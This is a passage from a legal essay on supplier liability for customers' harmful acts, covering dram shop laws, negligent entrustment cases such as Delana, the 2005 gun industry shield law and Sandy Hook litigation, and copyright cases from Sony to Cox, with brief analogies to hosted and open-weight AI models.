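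The median is slightly doubtful. The Community Guide's table lists reductions of 3.7, 6.4, 7.5, 8.8 and 11.3 percent for five of the six studies, and the middle figure is 7.5. The sixth study measured drinking and driving that people reported in a telephone survey, not deaths. Correcting the median makes little practical difference and, if anything, strengthens the result.

A larger doubt about these comparisons is that states often adopted dram shop liability when the public was angry about drunk driving. That anger also led to stricter policing and made driving home drunk less acceptable. Researchers can adjust for other laws, but not easily for a change in attitudes. The studies are also less independent than their number suggests, because most analyzed the same states over overlapping years.

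Even if liability did cause the reduction, a legislature could not use most of the studies to judge whether an Illinois rule works better than a New Jersey one, because they recorded only whether a state had liability. One of the studies that did distinguish between laws found that people were more likely to drink heavily, and to drive afterward, in states where a drunk adult could sue the bar over his own injuries.

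The data are also old, ending in 1995. Rammohan and colleagues warned that many of the caps and stricter rules of proof came later, so nobody knew whether the laws still worked as well. They found no study that compared the costs of liability with its benefits.

Finally, the studies mostly concern careless driving. Rammohan and colleagues mention one that found fewer homicides where bars were liable, but the accompanying table doesn't give the size of the effect. The evidence therefore supports the claim that suppliers who expect to be sued can reduce harm by careless customers, but there is little evidence about customers who intend to kill.

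A survey of license holders that Holder and colleagues analyzed gives some evidence of how bars responded. In states with high liability, 50 percent refused drinks to intoxicated customers more than once or twice a month, against 34 percent in states with low liability. Cheap-drink promotions such as happy hours were offered by 9 percent in high-liability states and 30 percent in low-liability states. But the two groups were equally likely to train their staff and to check customers' ages. Fewer than one in eight of the businesses that received the survey replied, and those that did may have been unusually careful.

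Opponents of liability often prefer inspection. The evidence for inspecting bars is thinner, since Rammohan and colleagues found only two studies, with conflicting results. In Michigan, after police began checking bars and warning their owners, service to actors pretending to be drunk fell by 14.8 percent relative to bars elsewhere. In Washington State, such service rose by 82.6 percent after a similar campaign, although arrests of drunk drivers who had last drunk at those bars fell by 31.2 percent. Two studies are too few to show that inspection fails, but the evidence from bars does not favor replacing lawsuits with it.

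### Handing a dangerous thing to the wrong person

Negligent entrustment began with cases such as that of a father who lends his car to a reckless son. The usual statement of the rule is section 390 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, though many courts now consult the newer *Restatement*. Under section 390, someone who supplies a movable object is liable if they know or have "reason to know" that the recipient is likely to use it dangerously because of youth, inexperience or some other cause. The supplier is liable for physical harm to the recipient and to others whom they should have expected the use to endanger.

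Under section 12 of the same *Restatement*, a person has "reason to know" something if he already has information from which a reasonable person would infer it. "Should know" can require more, because it also covers facts that a careful person would have found out. If a customer tells a hardware clerk that he wants an axe to attack his neighbor, the clerk has reason to know that the customer is dangerous. If the customer says nothing, the clerk does not, even if an internet search would have turned up the customer's convictions for assault. Lawyers say that a person who was told a fact has *actual knowledge* of it, and that a person who had enough information to infer it has *constructive knowledge*.

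The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc* (2016) is an example of strong evidence that a supplier knew a customer was dangerous. On June 25, 2012, Janet Delana telephoned the Odessa Gun & Pawn shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her daughter, Colby Weathers. She told him that Weathers was severely mentally ill, had bought a gun there the previous month and had tried to kill herself. She gave her daughter's full name, birth date and social security number, and predicted that Weathers would return when her disability payment arrived.

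Two days later, the manager sold Weathers a gun and ammunition. Within an hour, she shot and killed her father, Tex Delana. A criminal court found her not guilty because of her mental illness and committed her to state care. She lived on disability payments, so she was unlikely ever to pay damages.

The manager recognized Weathers from her earlier purchase and remembered that she had seemed nervous and in a hurry. Medical evaluations suggested that her illness would have been apparent to him. So Delana had evidence of both actual and constructive knowledge. But Weathers had passed the required background check, and one of the shop's owners testified that he taught employees never to refuse a customer who passed. The shop thus relied on a check that applied to all buyers and ignored what its manager knew about Weathers.

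Delana sued the shop for her husband's death. The federal law that protects gun sellers from most such suits barred her ordinary negligence claim but makes an exception for negligent entrustment. The trial judge dismissed that claim too, because some Missouri decisions had held that selling something does not count as entrusting it. On this view, a person who sells a car, unlike one who lends it, keeps no control over it.

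Missouri's Supreme Court disagreed, because the official comment on section 390 expressly includes sellers and the danger does not depend on whether the customer has to return the object. The court also relied on *Bosserman v. Smith* (1920), which held a shopkeeper liable for selling dangerous fireworks to two young children, and *Tharp v. Monsees* (1959). In *Tharp*, a gas station owner avoided liability for selling gasoline to a boy because he had no reason to expect the boy to do anything dangerous with such a small amount. The court sent Delana's claim back to the trial court, and the shop later settled for $2.2 million.

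Delana had warned the shop about suicide, and her claim went forward even though her daughter killed someone else. Section 390 requires the supplier to know that the customer is likely to use the object dangerously, but not to predict the particular crime or victim. The rule could matter when a chatbot user talks only about ending his own life and then kills a relative.

### Why general knowledge is usually not enough

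Gun dealers know that some buyers will commit murder, and car dealers know that some will drive drunk, but courts generally do not treat this as knowledge that a particular customer is dangerous. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court emphasized that negligent entrustment depends on what the supplier knows, and declined to find that gun makers owed a general duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns.

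The reason is partly economic. Suppose one gun buyer in 100,000 will shoot a stranger, and each shooting does $5 million of harm. The expected harm is then $50 per sale. Having a psychologist interview every buyer might cost $200 per sale, which is more than the interviews could save even if they caught every killer. Now suppose a mother phones the shop, and what she says about her daughter raises the chance to one in 100. The expected harm of selling to the daughter is $50,000, and refusing costs the shop only the profit on one gun. Refusing her is clearly worthwhile, even though interviewing every other buyer still is not.

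Another concern is fairness to harmless customers. A shop that had to act on general suspicion would turn away people who looked nervous, poor or mentally ill, most of whom would have done no harm. The *Restatement (Third)* takes a similar view in comment h to section 19, under which sellers need not screen every buyer.

Lawmakers who want sellers to check every customer usually impose the duty by statute. Bars must refuse all minors, even sober and sensible ones, and can check age by looking at an identity card. Licensed gun dealers must run background checks on buyers. Both checks are quick and ask a question with a definite answer. A court that tried to create such a duty itself would have to decide what sellers should ask, which answers should disqualify a buyer and how much delay honest customers should accept.

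The strongest objection to requiring individual knowledge is that it rewards a supplier for staying ignorant. The gun shop would have been in a better legal position if nobody had answered the telephone. The "should know" standard of *Rappaport* weakens this incentive, because a bartender who doesn't watch his customers is still responsible for what a careful bartender would have seen. Section 390 weakens it less, because "reason to know" generally depends on information the supplier already has. For an AI provider, this difference could decide whether it is legally safer to read users' conversations or leave them unread.

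### What the rules assume about the supplier

The rule in *Rappaport* works because a bartender meets every customer in person and can see him sway or hear him slur. He also sells one drink at a time, so he can refuse each new order. Negligent entrustment requires less contact, since the gun shop got its most important information by telephone from somebody else. But the supplier must still be able to identify the customer and withhold the object. A lender may also be able to take it back.

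A hosted chatbot has some of these features. Nobody at the company sees the user, but he may describe his plans more plainly than a drunk customer describes his condition. The provider can refuse the next request, as a bartender can refuse the next drink, and a victim would have an exact record of what the user typed instead of a toxicologist's estimate. But a bartender watches a few dozen people, while a large provider has hundreds of millions of users and relies mostly on software to read their messages. Whether a provider "knows" what its software has flagged is a central issue in the lawsuits over ChatGPT users who killed.

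Section 390 also fits a hosted service awkwardly because it covers a "chattel", a movable piece of property, and the user of a hosted model never receives one. Missouri's judges allowed a claim that met the federal definition of entrustment, whatever state law called it, and another court might be as flexible about a service. If not, a plaintiff could still use *Rappaport*'s reasoning, since the New Jersey court applied ordinary negligence rather than a special rule about objects.

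Both rules mostly fail for a developer that publishes its weights, because anyone can download the file, often without giving a real name, and the developer has no later chance to refuse. Unlike a bar, the developer can choose a form of release in which it never deals with its users. It might be liable if it sent the weights directly to somebody it had been warned about, but a public release involves no such decision about an individual. A company that hosts the published model does deal with users and could be treated like a bar, but a misuser can avoid the host by running the model on his own computer.

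## Shielding an industry: the law on gun makers and sellers

Like a developer that publishes its model's weights, a gun maker seldom deals with the people who misuse its product. It sells to distributors, which sell to shops, and a murderer may get the gun from a shop, a relative or a burglar. Before 2005, most American courts refused to hold gun makers liable for shootings. That year Congress passed a statute that generally protects them from such claims in every state, so when a shooter cannot pay, his victims usually bear the loss.

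### The suits of the 1990s

Victims and their families had filed dozens of suits against gun makers since the early 1980s, according to the law review article *Halberstam v. Daniel and the Uncertain Future of Negligent Marketing Claims* (1998). Cities later sued too. Georgia's legislature responded with a law, backed by the National Rifle Association, that barred other cities in the state from suing and threatened a suit Atlanta had already filed, according to the article *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (2001).

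One group of plaintiffs, relatives of people killed with handguns, did persuade a jury after suing 49 makers in federal court in New York in January 1995. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), they argued that the makers shipped more guns than honest buyers wanted to states with weak gun laws, knowing that the surplus would reach criminals in states with strict ones. They wanted makers to supply only established shops and to train salespeople to recognize *straw purchasers*, who buy guns for somebody else.

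Stephen Fox joined the suit after a friend shot him and left him permanently disabled. Nobody found the gun, which the friend had apparently bought out of the trunk of a car, so Fox could not show who had made it. The trial judge let the plaintiffs rely on *market share liability*, under which each maker pays a part of the damages equal to its share of the market. The jury found that 15 of the 25 makers on trial had been careless. It set the damages for Fox and his mother at $4 million but held only three makers liable to them. Those three had about 13 percent of the market, so together they owed $522,000.

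The federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether state law allowed the claim. The judges answered that the makers had owed Fox no duty. A duty to control other people's conduct arises only from certain relationships, such as employer and worker or landlord and tenant, where the defendant is best placed to prevent the harm and only a limited group of people can sue. The claims against gun makers had no such limit, and there were 7,402 handgun murders in 1998 alone. The makers were also several steps away from the crimes. One of the original plaintiffs was a widow whose husband had been killed with a revolver stolen from its lawful owner in a burglary two weeks earlier.

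The judges also found the evidence weak. The plaintiffs had not shown that different marketing would have kept a gun from Fox's friend, and the reforms they proposed would have cut off many honest dealers. But the judges left open that a maker might have a duty to stop supplying particular distributors if it knew they were regularly selling large numbers of guns to traffickers.

In 1998, 1.2 percent of dealers accounted for over 57 percent of the crime guns that investigators traced to dealers still in business. These federal figures suggested that some dealers might be supplying criminals, but the judges pointed out that a dealer could be in that group because it sold a lot of guns lawfully, or because thieves had robbed it. Makers could not easily find out the reason, since the federal agency that traces guns did not tell them the results. The plaintiffs' own police experts agreed that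 makers should not investigate trafficking themselves, because doing so might endanger undercover officers.

The judges also rejected market share liability. New York had allowed it for DES, a drug that many companies made in identical form. But guns differ and each maker sold them in its own way, so a maker's market share did not measure the risk it had created. A hacking victim who cannot tell which AI model the hacker used probably could not rely on market share liability either, because models differ in their abilities and safeguards.

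### What the 2005 Act bars

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act became law in October 2005. Its official text, which the federal government publishes on govinfo, bars suits against makers, sellers and their trade associations over harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun or ammunition. The bar applies in state and federal courts, and to fines and court orders as well as damages. Congress also told judges to dismiss pending cases immediately. The Act allows six kinds of case:

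1. A victim may sue a supplier who has been convicted of transferring a gun for use in a crime.
2. A victim may sue a seller for negligent entrustment, or for *negligence per se*, which means carelessness proved by the breach of a safety law.
3. Anyone may sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law, state or federal, "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the breach was a proximate cause of the harm. Lawyers call this the *predicate exception*, because the suit depends on a separate, or predicate, violation.
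4. A buyer may sue for breach of contract or warranty.
5. An injured person may sue over a defect in design or manufacture, if someone was using the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
6. The US Attorney General may enforce the federal gun laws.

The second exception let Janet Delana sue the shop that sold her daughter a gun. But it covers only a "seller", which the Act defines as an importer, a dealer or an ammunition seller. So it gives little help to someone suing a maker for continuing to supply a dealer it knows to be corrupt, a kind of claim that New York's judges had left open.

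The fifth exception does not help a victim if someone fired the gun in "a volitional act that constituted a criminal offense", because the law treats that act as the sole proximate cause of the injury. A person hurt when a badly made pistol goes off in its holster can still sue the maker, but someone shot by a robber cannot argue that the pistol should have had a lock that only its owner could open. For guns, Congress thus brought back the old rule that the last wrongdoer alone is responsible, much as California's legislature did for drunk drivers.

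The clause weakens the incentive to make guns safer for strangers. Suppose again that one gun in 100,000 is used in a shooting that does $5 million of harm, so the expected harm is $50 a gun. A lock that would prevent half of those shootings saves $25 a gun. If it costs $10 to fit and inconveniences the owner by another $5, a careful maker would include it. Under the Act, a maker that leaves it out owes nothing to the victims of criminal shootings. The maker will fit the lock only if another law requires it or customers ask for it. In Hay and Spier's model, buyers with few assets do not ask for it.

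### Marketing and the Sandy Hook settlement

On December 14, 2012, Adam Lanza killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut and then shot himself. He used a Bushmaster rifle, made by a group of companies that included Remington. His mother had bought it legally in March 2010. In 2014 the estates of nine victims sued the companies that had made, distributed and sold the rifle.

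Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected most of their case. In *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC* (2019), Justice Palmer wrote that selling a lawful rifle to civilians did not make the companies responsible for crimes committed with it. The negligent entrustment claim also failed. The maker had sold the rifle to a distributor, which sold it to a shop, which sold it to Lanza's mother, and the families gave no specific reason to think any of those buyers would misuse it.

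The families also alleged that the companies had advertised the rifle for use in illegal, military-style attacks, and this theory survived by a vote of 4 to 3, according to *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Day Pitney. One advertisement read, "Forces of opposition, bow down. You are single-handedly outnumbered." Lanza had dreamed of joining the Army Rangers, and the families said he chose this rifle from several weapons in the house partly because of its military image. Their theory is an inducement test, because it depends on whether the company promoted the wrongful use.

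To overcome the 2005 Act, the families relied on the predicate exception and a Connecticut law against unfair trade practices. Although that law does not mention guns, the majority held that it was "applicable" to marketing them, to the extent that it prohibits advertising dangerous products for illegal purposes. The federal appeals court for New York had read the exception more narrowly in 2008, when it held that New York City could not sue gun companies under a general law against public nuisances. In November 2019 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal, *Remington Arms Co. v. Soto*, in a one-line order.

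The families never had to prove at trial that an advertisement had influenced Lanza, which would have been difficult. Remington was bankrupt when its insurers settled for $73 million in February 2022. Insurance Journal's *4 Insurers, 5 Policies to Pay $73M Sandy Hook Settlement* (2022) traces that figure to five policies that four insurers had issued for the year of the shooting, with limits totaling $76 million. One insurer had already paid $2.5 million on a related claim and had to hold back $500,000 for another suit, which left $73 million. The families had rejected an offer of $33 million in July 2021.

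So the amount of insurance determined what the families received, an average of about $8 million for each of the nine. The settlement could hardly change Remington's conduct, but the families' lawyer hoped it would affect other gun companies and their insurers and banks. The families also insisted that Remington release thousands of pages of internal documents, which they would not have obtained through a payment from a public fund.

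### Mexico's suit against the makers

Mexico tried to use the predicate exception on a much larger scale. It sued seven American gun makers and a distributor over the guns that traffickers carry across the border. According to Celis (2025), the complaint alleged negligence, public nuisance and defective products, on the theory that the companies had failed to take reasonable care to prevent the trafficking. The 2005 Act bars such claims on their own, so Mexico also needed a knowing violation of a statute. It argued that the companies had aided and abetted dealers who broke federal law by selling to traffickers, because the companies knew some dealers did this and kept supplying the market.

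In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson, reversing an appeals court that had let part of it proceed, as Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* reported. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not "an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to keep within the law, a passage the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy quoted with approval in *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025).

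Aiding and abetting requires a person to take part in a crime and to want it to succeed. A maker that sells to every licensed distributor on the same terms may know that a few dealers down the chain are breaking the law. It may profit from their crimes, but it is indifferent to them and has not joined in any particular one. *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) quotes one justice's point that Mexico had not identified the dealers whose violations the makers had allegedly assisted.

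The evidence was stronger in an older case, *Suchomajcz v. Hummel Chemical Co.* (1975), which New York's judges discussed in *Hamilton*. There, a company sold chemicals to a particular retailer, knowing that the retailer would use them in illegal firecracker kits.

The Court accepted that a maker that aided an illegal sale could be liable for what a third party later did with the gun, and held only that Mexico's allegations fell short. A lawsuit can still succeed under the Act if the plaintiff can connect the maker to particular illegal sales. That is hard to do from outside the company, because a plaintiff, like Mexico, must make plausible allegations before it can demand the maker's documents.

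### State laws written to fit the exception

Several states have tried to make these suits easier by passing the kind of statute that the predicate exception requires. New York's 2021 law, which applies only to the gun industry, bars companies from "knowingly or recklessly" contributing to a condition that endangers public safety in the state through unlawful or unreasonable conduct. Companies must also use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their products from unlawful buyers and users. The law's examples include guarding stock against theft and screening out straw purchasers and people at risk of harming themselves or others.

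The state's attorney general, a city's lawyers or any injured person can sue if a breach harms the public. New York's legislature thus created much of the duty that the state's highest court had refused to create in *Hamilton*. The law also goes further than negligent entrustment usually does, because a company may have to look for dangerous customers as well as refuse those it has been warned about.

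The gun industry sued to block New York's law before anyone had enforced it. In July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the law in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025). The judges reasoned that the 2005 Act was meant to stop courts from stretching general laws to cover gun companies, and that it did not clearly prevent state legislatures from writing laws for the industry. New York's statute expressly regulates guns, so it can serve as the predicate for a suit the Act allows. The judges said a suit could satisfy both laws if, for example, a company knowingly skipped background checks and illegally sold a gun to someone who then shot the plaintiff.

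The industry had challenged the law as a whole, so it had to show that every possible application would be invalid. The ruling therefore left the harder cases undecided. New York's law covers reckless conduct, while the federal exception requires a knowing violation, and New York's law does not expressly require the violation to be a proximate cause of the harm. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result only because an earlier decision of his court required it. He called the law "nothing short of an attempt to end-run" the federal Act and expected judges to dismiss suits that did not prove both knowledge and causation.

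New York's *Brief in Opposition* (James, Underwood and colleagues, 2026) told the US Supreme Court that the ruling being challenged was the first by an appeals court on the new state laws, and that the justices should wait for a case with real facts. The justices declined to hear the industry's appeal on June 15, 2026 (710 WOR, *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge To New York Firearms Liability Law*, 2026).

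Such cases are already under way in New Jersey, which passed a similar law in 2022. The state has sued two companies that allegedly sold kits for untraceable guns and a shop that allegedly left a stack of guns unsecured before thieves took them. It has also sued Glock over pistols that are allegedly easy to convert into automatic weapons. The Glock suit concerns design, where the federal Act protects makers most strongly, so its outcome may show how much liability a state statute can restore.

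The industry is also challenging New Jersey's law in federal court. A trial judge declined to consider the challenge while the state's own suits were pending. On September 8, 2026, a federal appeals court reversed that decision because the trade association that brought the challenge was not a defendant in any of those suits. The appeals court did not rule on whether the law is constitutional (Janoski, 2026, *Appeals court revives suit over NJ firearms law*).

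### The case for the shield

Defenders of the 2005 Act argue that a careful company that legally sells a working gun through licensed dealers has done nothing wrong and should not have to pay for its misuse. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In WLF Victory, Supreme Court Clarifies Limits of Aiding-and-Abetting Liability* (2025), a press release from a group that supported the makers against Mexico, argued that aiding a crime takes more than "the routine sale of a legal product". Congress also wanted to protect the supply of guns for hunting and self-defense. A maker that had to insure the public against murder would charge more for every gun, passing the cost of other people's crimes on to honest customers.

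The fear of ruin is reasonable too. If juries had awarded $4 million, as they did to Fox and his mother, for each of the 7,402 handgun murders in 1998, the total for that year would have been nearly $30 billion. Judge Jacobs argued that suits could destroy the industry even without such awards, through legal costs and difficulty buying insurance or raising money. Fortune (2022) reported that lawsuits and retailers' restrictions on sales had hurt Remington after Sandy Hook.

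Defenders of the shield also object to judges and juries making national policy on guns. Congress complained that a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury" could do so by expanding liability in ways no legislature had approved. Ball makes a similar complaint about AI. But this argument does not count against New York's new law, since elected legislators passed it.

These reasons justify blocking suits like Mexico's better than they justify the clause on design. Before 2005, courts dismissed most claims against remote makers without a special statute, as in *Hamilton*. A negligence claim over a missing lock is narrower than a claim that nobody should have sold the gun. The maker can compare the cost of one feature with the injuries it would prevent, and change the next model. The Act stops such a negligence claim whenever a criminal pulled the trigger, however cheap the lock. Unlike Ball's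 proposed bargain for AI developers, the Act requires nothing in return and has no general exception for gross negligence.

New York's judges refused to impose a duty on gun makers partly because the makers could not realistically prevent the shootings. Much of this argument from remoteness does not apply to a hosted AI model, because no distributor, shop or thief stands between the provider and the user. A developer that publishes its weights is as remote from the misuser as a gun maker is, and could use the remoteness defense. But a licensed dealer must check anyone who buys a new gun, while nobody checks the people who download a model.

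## Liability only for intended wrongs: file-sharing services and internet providers

Congress protected gun makers from liability, but much of the legal protection for companies whose customers illegally copy music and films comes from the US Supreme Court. In March 2026 the Court ruled that a company contributes to its customers' copyright infringement only if it intends the infringement, and that merely serving people it knows to be infringing is not enough.

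### Too many wrongdoers to sue

Most people who copied songs without permission could have paid for a few of them, but suing them was impractical because there were millions of them and each owed too little to justify a lawsuit. Suppose a million people each copy $100 worth of music, and suing any one of them costs $5,000. The copyright owners lose $100 million, but suing everybody would cost $5 billion. Suing a few people hardly deters the rest, since someone with a one in 10,000 chance of a $20,000 judgment expects to lose only $2.

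Record companies sued some individuals anyway. One jury awarded $675,000 against a student, Joel Tenenbaum, over thirty songs. Copyright law allows *statutory damages*, which a court can grant without proof of any loss, of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement. Few students could pay that much, even if they could have afforded the songs, so the size of the award itself makes them judgment-proof.

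A single suit against a common supplier is much cheaper. Landes and Lichtman (2003), in *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement*, asked whether that reasoning should extend to companies that make photocopiers or computers or provide internet access. The answer depends on what the supplier can do. If it can block half the copying in the example for $10 million, it prevents a $50 million loss. If it can stop the copying only by closing a service that lawful users value at $200 million, closing it costs those users twice what the copyright owners were losing.

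### The video recorder

The first important test came from *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder. Most customers recorded television programs to watch later, which the Supreme Court held to be lawful. But some built up libraries of tapes, and about a quarter fast-forwarded through the commercials. Sony knew that some customers would infringe.

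The Court ruled for Sony because the recorder was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". The Court borrowed this test from patent law, under which the seller of an ordinary component is not liable when a buyer uses it to build a machine that someone else has patented. A court can presume that a seller intended infringement if the product has no other use, but it cannot infer that intent merely from the sale of a product with substantial lawful uses. Sony had not encouraged illegal copying, and it had no control over a recorder after selling it.

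The ruling also protected uses that nobody could yet measure. Video recorders later became mainly a way to watch bought and rented films, which gave the studios a large new market. A court weighing the recorder's harms against its benefits in 1984 would probably have missed most of the benefits.

### Napster's index

Unlike Sony, Napster stayed in contact with its customers. Its users kept music files on their own computers, but Napster's servers held an index of the file names. When a user searched for a song or an artist, the server found another user who had the file, and the two computers connected directly to copy it. Up to 87 percent of the files available may have been copyrighted.

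In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit applied a knowledge test, under which an operator contributes to infringement if it learns of specific infringing material on its system and fails to remove it. The fact that people could use Napster's system to infringe was not enough to make it liable. The record industry had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files, and Napster could block the users who offered them. One of its founders had also written that Napster needed to stay ignorant of users' real names because they were exchanging pirated music.

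The judges thought Napster was probably also liable under *vicarious liability*, which does not require knowledge of the infringement. In copyright law, it applies to a company that can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. Napster had reserved the right to close any account, and the free music attracted the users on whom its future revenue depended.

Vicarious liability began with employers, who pay for their workers' wrongs partly because the workers are unlikely to have much money. Courts extended it to dance halls whose hired bands played music without permission. Song owners could hardly track down every band, but the halls could control what the bands played. Vicarious liability is the closest copyright law comes to making a supplier pay because the wrongdoer can't, though the supplier must also have some control.

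The courts' orders effectively shut down Napster's original service. According to *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*, a chapter in an online textbook, the company settled for about $26 million and declared bankruptcy.

### Aimster and willful blindness

When a company's liability depends on what it knows, it has a reason to avoid finding out. Aimster, another music-sharing service, encrypted everything its users sent one another and then argued that it could not tell which songs they were copying. Writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, Posner (2003) rejected this argument in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*. He relied on the doctrine of *willful blindness*, under which someone who strongly suspects wrongdoing and takes steps to avoid confirming it is treated as knowing about it.

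Posner thought privacy valuable and did not hold that encryption itself is suspicious. He said only that a company that would otherwise be liable cannot escape by encrypting the evidence. This answers part of the objection that a knowledge test rewards ignorance, as it might have rewarded a gun shop that didn't answer the telephone. But willful blindness covers only a supplier that already suspects something and avoids finding out, not one that never looked because it had no suspicion.

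Posner argued that knowledge should not always be enough for liability. A shop that sells slinky dresses does not aid prostitution, he wrote, even if it knows which of its customers are prostitutes. But the owner of a massage parlor does aid prostitution if he knows that his staff sell only sex and never massages. Aimster was closer to the massage parlor. Its tutorial used only copyrighted songs as examples of file sharing, and for $4.95 a month its members could download the forty most popular songs with a single click. Aimster offered no evidence that anybody had used the service lawfully.

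Posner also wrote that even if a file-sharing service has lawful uses, a provider with substantial infringement must show that eliminating or greatly reducing it would be "disproportionately costly". This test resembles the Hand formula for negligence, but with the burden of proof on the provider. Aimster did not meet that burden because it had not shown that its kind of encryption added much value for lawful users.

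Posner upheld an order that had already shut Aimster down, partly because the service was unlikely ever to be able to pay the record companies' damages. Such an order can stop continuing harm when the supplier, like its users, cannot pay. It is less useful against a rare, sudden harm such as a shooting, which usually happens before anyone has a reason to sue.

### How Grokster answered the decentralized design

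Napster's index had given it knowledge and control, so programmers wrote software that did not need a central index. Two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, gave such programs away. A Grokster user's search went to a "supernode", another user's computer that the software had chosen to list the files available on other people's machines. The user then copied the file directly from the person who had it. Some versions of the network that StreamCast used had no supernodes, and each computer passed the search along to others. Neither company's servers handled the searches or the files, so neither company knew which songs people were copying or when.

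The design protected Grokster and StreamCast from liability in the lower courts. The Ninth Circuit held that a company whose product had substantial lawful uses was liable only if it knew of specific infringement while contributing to it and failed to act. The two companies contributed when they distributed their software, before any particular infringement had happened. But people had downloaded the programs more than 100 million times, and a statistician hired by the copyright owners found that nearly 90 percent of the files available on one network were copyrighted.

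The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005, reproduced on FindLaw). It explained that under *Sony*, courts may not presume bad intent from a product's design or sale, but may consider other evidence of it. If a company's statements or other active steps prove that it supplied a product in order to encourage illegal copying, it is liable for the copying its customers then do. The company does not need to know about any particular song, because it intended its customers to copy songs in general.

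The Court relied on three kinds of evidence:

1. **The customers they sought.** Both companies went after former users of Napster, whose free service was in legal trouble. A proposed StreamCast advertisement asked where Napster's users had gone "when the lights went off". An executive wrote that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", for the publicity.
2. **The lack of filters.** Neither company tried to reduce the infringement. StreamCast refused another firm's offer to help monitor it, and blocked the internet addresses of outsiders it suspected of monitoring.
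3. **The source of revenue.** Both sold advertising that appeared while people used the software, so they earned more as use increased, and most of the use was illegal.

The first kind matters most, because the Court said that a company could not be held liable merely for failing to install filters if its product had substantial lawful uses, and that the advertising revenue alone would not have been enough either. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the decision preserved *Sony*'s protection for technology with both lawful and unlawful uses.

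Under *Grokster*, therefore, a company that distributes the same software may escape liability if it is careful about what it writes. Seltzer (2006), in *Internet Law 2006*, a set of course materials, asked whether the move to decentralized programs after Napster was wicked inducement or "sensible risk management". Courts applying the inducement test would decide this from the company's statements and conduct, and lawyers can teach the next company to leave a less incriminating record. Goldman (2005), in *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*, a comment by a law professor, thought that the evidence of inducement was questionable even in *Grokster*, and that the Court had gone out of its way to make the companies lose.

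Grokster shut down in November 2005 as part of a settlement, and StreamCast lost in the trial court the next year. The lawsuits closed these services, but their effect on copying is harder to judge, because users of a closed service moved to another, as Napster's users had moved to Grokster. Record companies were still finding large-scale infringement in 2013 and 2014, the years covered by their suit against the internet provider Cox Communications.

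### Cox and the limits of knowledge

Cox has about six million subscribers. The record companies, including Sony Music, hired MarkMonitor to look for people sharing their songs and trace them to internet addresses. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying subscribers' connections that someone had used to infringe. No matching count exists from Napster's time, so we can't tell from the notices whether the earlier suits had reduced infringement.

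Cox warned subscribers after a second notice. After more notices it suspended their service, at first until they responded to the warning and later until they telephoned. After thirteen it considered ending their service for good. Cox maintained that these steps stopped 98 percent of the infringement identified in the notices. The record companies replied that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. They also had messages in which employees resisted acting on the notices because Cox would lose revenue.

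In 2019, a jury found Cox liable for willfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 a work (Stohr, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). A federal appeals court threw out the award because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement and so was not vicariously liable. But the court upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement by continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing.

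The Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) reversed that finding on March 25. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a service provider contributes to infringement only if it intends customers to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this in two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as in *Grokster*.
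- **A tailored service.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. The Betamax passed this test.

Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement, and internet access has many lawful uses. Knowing that some customers will infringe and doing too little to stop them does not amount to intent.

Thomas gave two main reasons. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so the Court was unwilling to go beyond the kinds of liability it had already recognized. And its decisions since 1911 had treated a seller's mere knowledge of a buyer's unlawful plans as insufficient. The record companies objected that a 1998 law protects internet providers that cut off repeat infringers, and that this protection would be pointless if providers were never liable for serving them. Thomas answered that the law only creates defenses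 to liability.

*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) observed that the majority seemed to reject a test that appeals courts had used for more than fifty years, under which a company was liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. That test was the first ground of the *Napster* decision. Posner's cost test is probably invalid too, because it holds a supplier liable for not taking affordable precautions. But Aimster might still lose today, since its tutorial invited people to infringe. The Court did not review vicarious liability, so *Napster*'s second ground may survive.

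### Aiding and abetting a killing

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed that a provider could be liable only if it induced infringement or tailored its service to it. She thought the majority's rule would let a provider sell a connection to a customer who said that a competitor had cut him off for years of piracy. She would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted its customers' infringement, under principles the Court had applied three years earlier in a case about a massacre.

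On January 1, 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov shot 39 people dead at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on the orders of the terrorist group ISIS. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal law that lets American victims of an act of international terrorism recover damages from anyone who knowingly gave it substantial assistance. ISIS had used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise money, and the family alleged that the companies knew this and did too little to remove the group.

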